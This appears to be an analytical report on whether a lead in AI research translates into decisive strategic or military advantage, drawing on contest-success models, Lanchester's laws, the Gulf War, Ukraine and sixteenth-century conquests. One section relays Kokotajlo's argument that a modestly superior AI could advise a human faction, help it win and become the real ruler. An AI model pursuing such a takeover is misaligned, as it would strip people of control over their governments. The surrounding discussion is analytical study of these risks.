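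Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once without lastingly speeding up. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A laggard that judges the leader by its released products can therefore underestimate how quickly it is falling behind.

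METR's finding does not show a ceiling at two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, which matters most for a cap, along with most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them, and that this compute explains part of the acceleration. The estimate uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

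In this formula, a leader with three times the compute and the same labour makes 1.6 times the progress, and it needs three times both inputs to make three times the progress. The formula assumes there is no hard cap on progress, so a thousand times the labour with the same compute gives 45 times the progress, while Epoch AI's estimate of the bottleneck would allow less than six. Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

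A time lead can also raise research speed. Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI's efficiency at choosing experiments doubles about every three months. A developer three months ahead would get twice as much from each unit of experimental compute, which by Greenblatt's formula means about 1.4 times the progress with the same chips and labour. The leader keeps this advantage only until it puts its best model on sale, because the laggard can then use that model to choose its own experiments.

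### Algorithms, compute and what a copier gets

Rivals can copy the leader's advantage more easily if it lies mainly in ideas than if it lies in chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

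The original post concludes that it will be difficult to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a laggard that learned the algorithms could train a near-frontier model on a fairly modest cluster. But discovering how to train a model takes much more compute than training it, because the discovery may require hundreds of failed experiments. Kaplan's figures therefore weaken the idea that a chip shortage stops a laggard from copying the leader, but a shortage could still stop it from taking the lead.

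A copier with less compute may still gain less from an algorithm than its inventor, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines one that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If the benefit rises evenly with each tenfold increase in compute, a laggard that trains with a third of the leader's compute at the top of that range would get a multiplier of about 740 instead of 1,000. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses milder invented numbers, a benefit of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and four times at 10²⁵, which would give the laggard about 3.5 instead of four. So a laggard with a third of the leader's compute would still get most of the benefit of copying, unless the benefit rises abruptly at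 a scale it can't reach. Davidson argues that scale-dependence also slows self-improving AI only slightly, because companies probably remeasure their algorithmic progress every few months.

### How advances reach rivals

Distillation is the fastest channel with public evidence behind it. Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers as training data. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves developers from building their own data pipelines. It also says that Chinese developers use American models for their own AI research, which narrows the gap in research speed as well as in technology. OpenAI and Google have also condemned distillation, though all three companies have a commercial interest in stopping it.

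Distillation lets a rival train on a model's answers, but not on the reactions of millions of customers to those answers. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that closed developers will pull ahead where they can train models continuously on feedback from their users.

Staff who change employers take methods with them, and a rival that stole the leader's model weights would have the leader's model as it was on the day of the theft. Both are hard to count. But companies clearly think that information alone can help rivals. METR quotes Anthropic as explaining that its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that revealing even how much compute its training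 runs use hurts the company competitively.

Chip controls, by contrast, mainly slow the laggard's own research. Anthropic cites an analysis that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese developers say that scarce compute is holding them back. But the controls don't stop all access to restricted chips. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. As of May 2026, American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to close that loophole, but the Senate had not passed it.

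Illustration 3 gives a sense of how much these measures could achieve. If the leader does research three times as fast and the lag is three months, d must be about 2.7. If chip controls raised the leader's speed advantage to 11, the compute ratio Anthropic expects from tighter controls, the lag would grow only to about 4.1 months. To reach the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for, copying would also have to slow to between a third and a sixth of its present rate. Anthropic argues that the two kinds of control reinforce each other, since distillation requires a minimum amount of compute. Neither does much to stop ideas from spreading through published research or people who change jobs.

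## How much a technological edge raises the odds of winning

The stronger side in a conflict usually wins. A leader whose weapons are three times as good as the laggard's could be a modest favourite or almost certain to win, depending on the kind of conflict.

### From a ratio of strength to a chance of winning

Economists describe this relationship with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' strengths into their chances of winning. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, analysed the usual version, which Gordon Tullock had introduced to study lobbying and similar competitions. If r is the ratio of the leader's strength to the laggard's, the leader's chance of winning is:

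p = r^m/(1 + r^m)

The decisiveness exponent, m, determines how sharply the chance of winning rises with the ratio, r. The leader's odds of winning are r^m to 1, so a threefold advantage gives odds of 3 to 1 when m is 1, 9 to 1 when m is 2, and 81 to 1 when m is 4.

| Exponent m | 1.5 times as strong | 3 times as strong | 16 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 63% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 94% |
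| 2 | 69% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 84% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

A laggard with one-sixteenth of the leader's strength wins one conflict in five when m is 0.5, while a leader only 1.5 times as strong as its rival wins five in six when m is 4. The Elo formula that Kokotajlo applied to states is the same function on a logarithmic scale. His 400-point lead corresponds to a threefold advantage if m is about 2.1.

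The ratio r measures total strength, which depends on soldiers, money and factories as well as technology. Hirshleifer notes that the formula can weight each side's resources by their effectiveness. If the leader's weapons are three times as effective but the laggard has three times as many, r is 1 and the chances are even.

The formula can also include an advantage that doesn't grow with the exponent. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) gives a version with a separate multiplier for each side, which can represent the advantage a defender usually has. If better technology works like this multiplier, a threefold edge gives odds of 3 to 1 whatever m is. If instead the multiplier represents defence and triples the laggard's odds, a leader that attacks with a threefold advantage has an even chance when m is 1, a 75% chance when m is 2 and a 96% chance when m is 4. *How Does the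 Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses contest functions to study how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more.

Other versions allow for a stalemate by adding a constant to the denominator. Suppose the leader's strength is 3, the laggard's is 1 and the constant is 4. The leader then wins 37.5% of conflicts and loses 12.5%, and the other half end in stalemate. The leader is still three times as likely to win as to lose, but it would be rash to call its advantage decisive.

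#### When the gap matters more than the ratio

Hirshleifer's main point in 1989 was that the chance of winning may depend on the difference between the two sides' strengths and not on their ratio. The formula is then:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−kD))

Here D is the leader's strength minus the laggard's, and k plays the role of m. If k is 0.04, a leader with 30 units of strength against 10 has a 69% chance of winning, while one with 150 against 50 has a 98% chance, although the ratio is three in both cases. If this formula describes conflict between AI powers, a capped ratio becomes more decisive as both sides grow.

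Hirshleifer expects the ratio of the two sides' efforts to matter when they meet on a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference to matter when the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the difference formula, even a side that doesn't fight keeps something, because finding and seizing everything it owns takes the victor effort. In one of his examples, a side that puts in no effort against an opponent that puts in about 66 units still keeps 6.7% of the prize, while the ratio formula would leave it with nothing. He thinks the difference formula better explains why countries sometimes surrender without a fight, and why two rivals sometimes both choose not to fight.

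### How decisive conflict can be before a balance breaks down

Hirshleifer's later paper *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) models long-term rivals with no government above them. Each divides its resources between producing things and fighting to seize or defend them. The balance between them lasts only if each side earns enough to survive and extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, which requires the exponent m to be below about one.

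In a simplified model, each side always spends the same share of its income on fighting. If the ratio of the two sides' incomes is r before a round of fighting, that round divides the total income in the ratio r^m.

| Exponent m | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 12 | 41 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 6,561 |

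When m is below one, each round narrows the gap, and when it is above one, each round widens it. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), Hirshleifer concludes that because "success feeds on success", one side will probably dominate in the long run unless m is relatively low. A capped lead in research could still compound if the leader kept fighting and used its gains in the next fight.

In practice the weaker side often spends a larger share of its income on fighting than the stronger side, because it has more reason to fight hard. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) describes how poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones as a result. The richer side pulls ahead only if m is high enough. In the simplified version, a laggard with a third of the leader's income could match the leader's fighting effort by spending three times as large a share, and the two would then split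 the next round's income equally.

The limit of one also assumes that each side is a single decision-maker. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) models groups whose members each decide how much to fight, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. There the balance survives even when m is well above one, although a higher m makes it easier to upset. The model seems closer to a coalition of laggards than to a state with a single command.

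### What sets the exponent

Jia and Skaperdas describe the exponent m as a measure of noise. When m is near zero, the result is close to a lottery, and when m is very large, the stronger side nearly always wins. They also describe a contest in which each side makes several independent attempts and only its best one counts. If the leader makes three times as many attempts as the laggard and the attempts are equally good on average, the leader has the best one 75% of the time. A side that is three times as strong has the same odds when m = 1. When m is above 1, the equivalent number of attempts grows more than proportionally with strength.

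Estimates from battle records put the exponent at about 0.7 for 315 European battles of the seventeenth century and about 3.4 for 188 engagements of the Second World War. At those values, a threefold advantage gives a 68% and a 98% chance of winning, respectively. But the first estimate counts only soldiers, while the second compares overall combat power, so part of the difference may come from better measurement.

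The effect of technology is harder to find in such records. Jia and Skaperdas report a study by Rotte and Schmidt that uses a database of battles between 1600 and 1989. Good leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27 and better intelligence by 26. Each one-point increase in the ratio of forces added about five points. The estimated effect of technology was slightly negative and not statistically significant. However, Reiter and Stam used the same database and counted technology among six indicators of success.

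Military historians already knew who had won when they scored each army's technology and leadership, so they may have credited winners with better leaders. Opposing armies may also have had similar weapons in most cases, which would mean the records contain few examples of the large technological edges that matter here.

### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, modelled a battle in 1916 by asking how quickly each side destroys the other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a modern account. Suppose the leader has A units, each of which destroys a enemy units per hour, and the laggard has B units, each of which destroys b per hour. Then:

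dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, B reaches zero first and the leader wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this result is called the square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

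Suppose the leader's units are three times as effective as the laggard's and the two sides start with equal numbers. When the laggard has lost all its units, the leader still has √(2/3), or about 82%, of its own. But if the laggard starts with more than √3 (about 1.7) times as many units as the leader, the leader loses.

MacKay also describes a linear law, under which fighting strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, rather than by numbers squared. It fits hand-to-hand combat, where only a limited number of soldiers can reach the enemy at a time. It also fits artillery that fires blindly into an area, because a larger force in the same area gives the shells more to hit. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) similarly assigns linear laws to ancient combat and indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

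The table shows how a leader with threefold effectiveness does under each law.

| Laggard's numbers (leader = 1) | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leader wins with 82% left | leader wins with 67% left |
| 1.5 | leader wins with 50% left | leader wins with 50% left |
| 2 | laggard wins with 50% left | leader wins with 33% left |
| 3 | laggard wins with 82% left | both sides lose everything |

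A laggard with good factories would fare much better under the square law. To offset weapons sixteen times as effective as its own, it would need four times as many weapons as the leader under the square law and sixteen times as many under the linear law.

The leader can also reduce the advantage that the square law gives a larger force by fighting that force in parts. In MacKay's example, a force whose units are three times as effective loses to one twice its size. But if it can fight the two halves of the larger force one after the other, it wins both battles and keeps 58% of its units. An advantage in intelligence or in disrupting communications could therefore be worth more than an equal advantage in firepower, because it would stop the laggard from bringing its forces together.

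MacKay adds that a small, advanced force facing a huge one may fight under the linear law even when both sides aim their fire, because the small force always has plenty of targets while most of the large force can't find any. This holds at least early in the battle, and the larger side may still win.

Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's equations are the extreme case of the contest function in which m is infinite, so the side with more fighting strength is certain to win.

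#### Tests against real battles

Lanchester's laws fit the records of land battles badly. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine studies, mostly of two Second World War battles, Kursk and the Ardennes. None established the square law, and they did not really establish the linear law either. The institute, which studies historical combat, supplied the data for all nine, although it says other researchers did eight of them without its knowledge.

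Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) found that many versions of the equations fit about equally well and that none fit very well. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covered the whole campaign and included air attacks, but still found that neither the linear nor the square law fit. At Kursk, when researchers counted only the troops who fought each day, the linear law explained 62% of the variation in losses and the square law 29%.

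The best-known evidence for the square law is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of the American landing on Iwo Jima. But *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), which tests the law on Iwo Jima and Kursk, finds that it often predicts losses less accurately than a simple average would.

MacKay doesn't find this surprising. The square law assumes that everyone fights everyone else continuously, and nobody can collect accurate daily figures in such a battle. Where good records exist, they probably describe many small, separate engagements. Lanchester himself had air combat in mind when he proposed the law.

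In a more general equation, the power to which numbers are raised is estimated from battle data. MacKay reports one analysis of many battles in which fighting strength was effectiveness multiplied by numbers to the power 0.7. If that were right, a leader whose units were three times as effective would win unless the laggard had more than 4.8 times as many units, compared with 1.7 times under the square law. But the estimated power varies so much from battle to battle that MacKay considers such equations of little use for predicting any particular one. The laws show how a modest edge could be enough to win or could fall short, but they don't establish which to expect in a real war.

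### The Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is the main modern example of an advanced force decisively defeating a large, well-armed one, and Aschenbrenner uses it as his benchmark for what a lead in superintelligence could do. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early the next year with about five weeks of bombing and 100 hours of ground fighting.

American planners expected far more casualties in the Gulf War than the United States suffered. The US Third Army forecast a six-month war with up to 20,000 Americans killed or wounded in the first five days, according to *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*. In the whole war, 147 Americans were killed in action and 467 were wounded, according to American Heritage.

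Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, compares the coalition's losses in the 1991 Gulf War with those in earlier wars. The coalition lost about 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. That rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its invasions of Poland and France.

A threefold advantage could not explain such figures by itself. Under the square law, a force with threefold effectiveness and equal numbers loses 18% of its units, which for the coalition would have been about 146,000 people. To lose only 240, the coalition would have had to be about 1,650 times as effective as the Iraqi force, or several hundred times if the wounded are counted as well. The square law exaggerates the edge the coalition needed, because most Iraqi units surrendered or retreated before the coalition destroyed them, but a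 moderate gap in weapons was clearly not the only cause.

#### The usual explanations

Most accounts credit technology for the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War. On this view, precision bombs and other advanced weapons destroyed the Iraqi army or broke its will before coalition troops had to do much close fighting. The political scientist John Mueller notes in *The Perfect Enemy* that the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, when asked to explain the victory, mentioned weapons, technology, training, the quality of his troops and support from host countries, but not the enemy.

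The technological explanation strongly influenced later policy. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how the air campaigns of the 1990s, including the one over Kosovo, persuaded Americans that they could achieve their aims largely through air power. The Chinese military also took the Gulf War as proof that a technological revolution in warfare was under way. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), the Chinese military concluded that its land, sea and air forces had to learn to fight jointly, and paid less attention to the coalition's superior skill.

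The main rival explanation is that Iraq was unusually weak. Its soldiers had poor morale, training and leadership, and they may have been outnumbered.

#### Biddle's argument

Biddle thinks both explanations are wrong. Thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles survived the bombing, and some of the best Iraqi units fought back at close range, so neither air power nor a general collapse of morale can explain the low losses. American Marines also lost very few people, although many fought in older tanks without the newest equipment.

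His own explanation is that new technology and a large difference in skill multiplied each other's effects. Mistakes by Iraqi forces made them as easy to hit as targets on a test range. Against a more skilled opponent, coalition losses would probably have been much higher, even with the same weapons. The mistakes alone don't explain the result either, since many earlier armies made mistakes as bad as Iraq's without losing so lopsidedly.

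Biddle's main evidence is the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, an American armoured cavalry regiment encountered tanks of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans had thermal sights, which detect heat and so worked through the blowing sand. The Iraqis had piled sand in front of many of their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop American shells, and they showed where the tanks were. The Iraqis had also posted too few lookouts to warn of the attack. The Americans destroyed the Iraqi force and lost only a handful of vehicles.

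*73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) describes a computer simulation of the battle built by the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Biddle worked. Researchers used it to refight the battle with one condition changed. In some runs they removed American technology, such as the thermal sights. In others they corrected the Iraqi mistakes, so that the same defenders with the same old tanks were properly dug in and ready. Either change raised American losses far above the real ones. Losses were extremely low only when the Americans had the technology and the Iraqis made the mistakes.

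If Biddle is right, the advantage from a technological lead depends partly on how exposed the enemy is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advanced tank is twenty times as effective as an older one against enemies in the open but no better against well-hidden ones. Its advantage is twentyfold if every enemy tank is in the open, but averages only 2.9-fold if one in ten is. So the same technology could be overwhelming against one army and modest against another, and a laggard could reduce the leader's advantage by hiding its forces better, without inventing anything.

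#### Replies to Biddle

In a 1997 reply in *International Security*, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought that Biddle gave too little weight to the air campaign, and doubted how much his account of ground battles could show about future wars. In another reply in the journal that year, Daryl Press doubted that the low losses required advantages in both skill and technology.

Mueller's article, which appeared before Biddle's, supports a third objection, that the enemy's weakness was the decisive factor. If the Iraqis had little will to fight, the war did not seriously test American tanks or training. Biddle's best answer is the Republican Guard units at 73 Easting, which did fight and still inflicted almost no losses. But they were a small part of the Iraqi army, so they cannot show how the rest would have done.

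Biddle defended his explanation in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), which addresses why the coalition's loss rate was so low, a narrower question than why it won. The coalition would very probably have beaten a more skilful Iraq too, but with heavier losses. Losses matter for decisiveness because a leader that expects heavy ones may not attack at all.

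The simulations cover only one battle between particular units, and their results depend on the programmers' assumptions about how often crews see and hit their targets. They also can't show whether Iraqi soldiers with better positions would have chosen to keep fighting. They are good evidence that skill and technology interact in tank battles, but much weaker evidence about wars in which AI designs the weapons or commands the units.

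### Opponents who adapt

Iraq had almost no time to learn during the ground war, but Russia and Ukraine have had years, so their war shows what happens to a technological edge when both sides can study it and respond.

Ukraine received American HIMARS rocket launchers in the summer of 2022 and used them to destroy Russian ammunition depots. Russia moved its depots farther back and learned to jam the rockets' satellite guidance. The American Excalibur artillery shell, which also uses satellite guidance, lost its advantage even faster. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shell's hit rate fell from about 70% to about 6% in six weeks because Russian jamming had improved. That nearly twelvefold drop is larger than the advantage a threefold lead in quality would provide.

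Patt estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Small drones have gone through the same cycle. Both sides learned to jam their radio control links, Russia began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and cannot be jammed by radio, and Ukraine then built its own. Biddle argued in a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that new technology had not transformed the war, because soldiers on both sides could still protect themselves by dispersing, hiding and digging in.

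A series of short-lived advantages gives the leader a smaller edge in strength than the research effectiveness ratio suggests. Suppose the leader fields a new weapon every two months and the laggard every six, and each weapon works for three months before the other side counters it. On average, the leader has 1.5 new weapons working at a time and the laggard has 0.5. If each side's ordinary forces count as 1 unit of strength and each working new weapon adds 0.5, the leader has 1.75 units and the laggard 1.25. The leader's threefold advantage in research therefore gives it a 1.4-fold advantage in strength, and a 66% chance of winning when m is 2. If each side learned to counter new weapons in six weeks, the advantage in strength would fall to about 1.2-fold and the chance of winning to 60%.

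The example changes if AI speeds up invention more than it speeds up countermeasures. Suppose the leader fields a new weapon every week and the laggard fields one every three weeks, but countering each one still takes three months. The leader then has 13 working innovations and the laggard 4.3, and the ratio of strength is about 2.4. Factories and training limit how quickly either side can field new weapons and countermeasures. Software depends less on factories and training, so both sides could adapt much faster there.

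Neither Russia nor Ukraine has had to adapt alone. Ukraine has received weapons and intelligence from its allies, and Russia has bought components abroad. Both also survived the first months of the war, which a laggard has to do before it can learn from the leader's weapons. Russia expected to take Kyiv within days in 2022, but its attack failed even though it had far more tanks and aircraft.

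## Small forces that conquered large states

Ukraine had time to learn because it survived the first attack. Several sixteenth-century states lost their rulers or capitals to a few hundred Europeans before they could learn much. In a 2020 post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Kokotajlo used three of these conquests to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large part of the world.

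### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards had steel weapons, while the Aztecs fought on foot with weapons of stone, wood and copper, as Macmillan's *Why Did Cortés Win?* describes.

On his way inland, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to govern through him. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated this force and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses.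 They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and launched a general revolt. Smallpox spread through the region as they prepared to return.

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman counts 904 Europeans and some 75,000 native allies at the final siege of Tenochtitlan. Cortés had 13 small armed galleys built about fifty miles away, and his allies carried them in pieces to the lake around the city. The galleys beat the Aztec canoes and cut off the city's food. The city fell in August 1521, after three months.

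### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 167 men and no native allies. The empire was larger than the Aztec one, and its emperor, Atahualpa, had just won control of it in a civil war against his half-brother. According to PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel*, an Inca army of 80,000 was camped near the town of Cajamarca. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town square, ambushed him and took him alive. Hoffman estimates the emperor's bodyguard at 5,000 to 6,000, while PBS says the Spaniards killed more than 7,000 people, so at least one figure is probably wrong. The army outside did not attack, perhaps because it feared for Atahualpa's life. Atahualpa paid a ransom of 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold, and Pizarro executed him in 1533.

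The Spaniards then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who rebelled in 1536. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but 190 conquistadors and their native allies held Cuzco for a year against more than 100,000 men. Spanish factions also fought a civil war. *The Invention of Colonial Andean Worlds* (Andrien, 2011) reviews a book by Gonzalo Lamana, who thinks the Spaniards gained a decisive advantage only around 1550. The last Inca resistance ended in 1572, so Spain needed decades to control the country after Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa in an afternoon.

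### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ports that handled much of Asia's sea trade. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and secured Hormuz in 1515. At Malacca the defenders outnumbered his force nearly twenty to one, according to Hoffman, and Portuguese pikemen turned back their war elephants. He immediately built a fortress there. Such forts were almost impossible to take as long as ships could bring supplies and men. In 1568 the one at Malacca survived a siege by a force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies.

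The technological difference was much smaller than in the Americas. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) finds evidence of firearms in western India by the 1490s, before the Portuguese arrived, and in several battles Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armour and cannons were better, but not dramatically better.

Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route to Europe open to his competitors. Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016) therefore goes too far in crediting him with a "throttlehold" on Asian maritime commerce.

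### Kokotajlo's inference

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these conquests. He does not think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the other factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had spent decades building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

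From this he infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning, little knowledge of the region, and quarrels among its own members. An AI system that was better than its rivals, "but not that much better", might therefore take over too. It could advise a human faction, help it win, and end up as the real ruler, all without new physical weapons.

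Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail. He also says that one set of cases proves nothing about AI.

His explanation makes the cases less relevant to a lead in technology. If the conquistadors won through better judgement about whom to trust, threaten and betray, an AI leader would need an advantage in judgement as well as in weapons. Better AI might supply one, but we can't tell how large it would be from a threefold advantage in research effectiveness.

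### What historians credit

#### Allies

Europeans made up about 1.2% of the force that besieged Tenochtitlan. The historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples, according to a Publishers Weekly review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. He still gives weapons some role, and ICT, a Native American news outlet, lists Spanish steel among the causes he discusses, along with disease and political rivalries.

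Hoffman replies that the allies chose to fight beside Cortés because they could not beat the Aztecs without him. His weapons opened gaps in the Aztec lines, and the allies had the numbers to exploit them. This explains well why people joined a few hundred strangers, but it also means the Spaniards' technology was enough only where tens of thousands of people already wanted to overthrow the local power. A leader in AI could not count on finding such people inside a rival state.

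#### Disease

Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan late in 1520, killed the emperor and left an inexperienced successor to face the siege. Macmillan's textbook describes viruses as at least as important as military technology. Hoffman's view seems to have changed. In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011), he wrote that the European advantage in the Americas was "not military, but biological". In his 2015 book, he argues that disease is not a sufficient explanation. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, many Aztec warriors survived to defend the city, and the disease may not have reached Peru before Pizarro did. Disease also gave the Portuguese no advantage in the Indian Ocean, where people had the same immunity.

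Even if an epidemic had killed nine in ten people in an empire of five million, the survivors would still have outnumbered 500 Spaniards a thousand to one. But such an epidemic also kills commanders, disrupts harvests and leaves survivors caring for the sick, so fighting strength could fall much further than population. Kokotajlo accepts a version of this argument, in which a moderate advantage is enough if the region is already in chaos.

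#### Seized rulers

Both American empires were highly centralised, which let a small force capture one man and give orders through him. Hoffman notes that the Spaniards had much more trouble with less hierarchical peoples. The nomadic Plains Indians had no single ruler to seize, adopted parts of European technology and fought guerrilla wars into the nineteenth century.

Even with an ambush, Pizarro's men at Cajamarca had to defeat a force thirty times their size. Drawing on historians including John Guilmartin, a specialist in early modern warfare, Hoffman attributes their victory mainly to horsemen with swords and lances, together with discipline and experience. More than half of the men had probably fought Native Americans before. Firearms mattered less because they were slow to load.

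#### Ports instead of territory

The political scientist J. C. Sharman rejects the military explanation. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the drilled armies and other innovations that transformed war within Europe. In his view, Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. The Portuguese held forts on the coast and left the large land empires alone. In a review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*, Kinkel (2019) reports his argument that European trading rights in Asia depended on local goodwill.

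The New York Journal of Books review *Empires of the Weak* observes that Sharman's book reads like a refutation of Hoffman. The two disagree partly over definitions. Hoffman's "gunpowder technology" includes training, supply, administration and medieval weapons such as swords, because he wants it to cover everything that made victory more likely. With a definition that broad, almost any victory can be explained by technology. Sharman compares Europeans with other empire-builders. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review that finds his argument convincing, reports his point that the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building large land empires in the same era.

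Subrahmanyam and Parker take a position between the two, and it fits the evidence better. They think even a slight military advantage was decisive against societies isolated from Old World technology, as in the Americas. In Asia, Europeans met opponents who also had guns and steel, and 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire. Only the artillery fortress gave Europeans an advantage everywhere.

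### Cases with a larger edge

By the nineteenth century the gap between European and other armies was much wider and easier to measure.

#### The First Opium War

Britain fought China from 1839 to 1842 with about 20,000 soldiers and sailors at the peak. The Chinese army had around 800,000 men on paper, spread across a huge country. The British had better muskets and artillery, and steamships that could tow warships up rivers against the wind and current. Fewer than 100 British died in action, though disease killed many more. Perhaps 20,000 Chinese were killed or wounded. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, crosses the Yangtze. The next month the emperor's envoys signed a treaty that ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and promised an indemnity, but Britain did not try to govern China.

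China had known about gunpowder weapons for centuries, and its infantry used volley fire, in which rows of soldiers shoot in turn, about two hundred years before European infantry did. Hoffman thinks China fell behind by the late seventeenth century because European states fought one another constantly and spent heavily on it. In the 1780s France spent over 7% of its output on war and Britain 12%, well over twice China's share. Europe's faster improvement therefore had more than a century to accumulate before the Opium War. Chinese rulers had used Jesuit missionaries to improve their cannons in the seventeenth century, but access to European expertise did not ensure that they kept up.

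#### Omdurman

On 2 September 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 under Herbert Kitchener met about 52,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state in Sudan. Kitchener had machine guns, modern artillery, river gunboats and magazine rifles. Many of the Mahdists had older rifles, but most attacked across open ground with spears and swords. About 11,000 Mahdists died and perhaps 13,000 were wounded. Kitchener's army had 48 killed and about 380 wounded.

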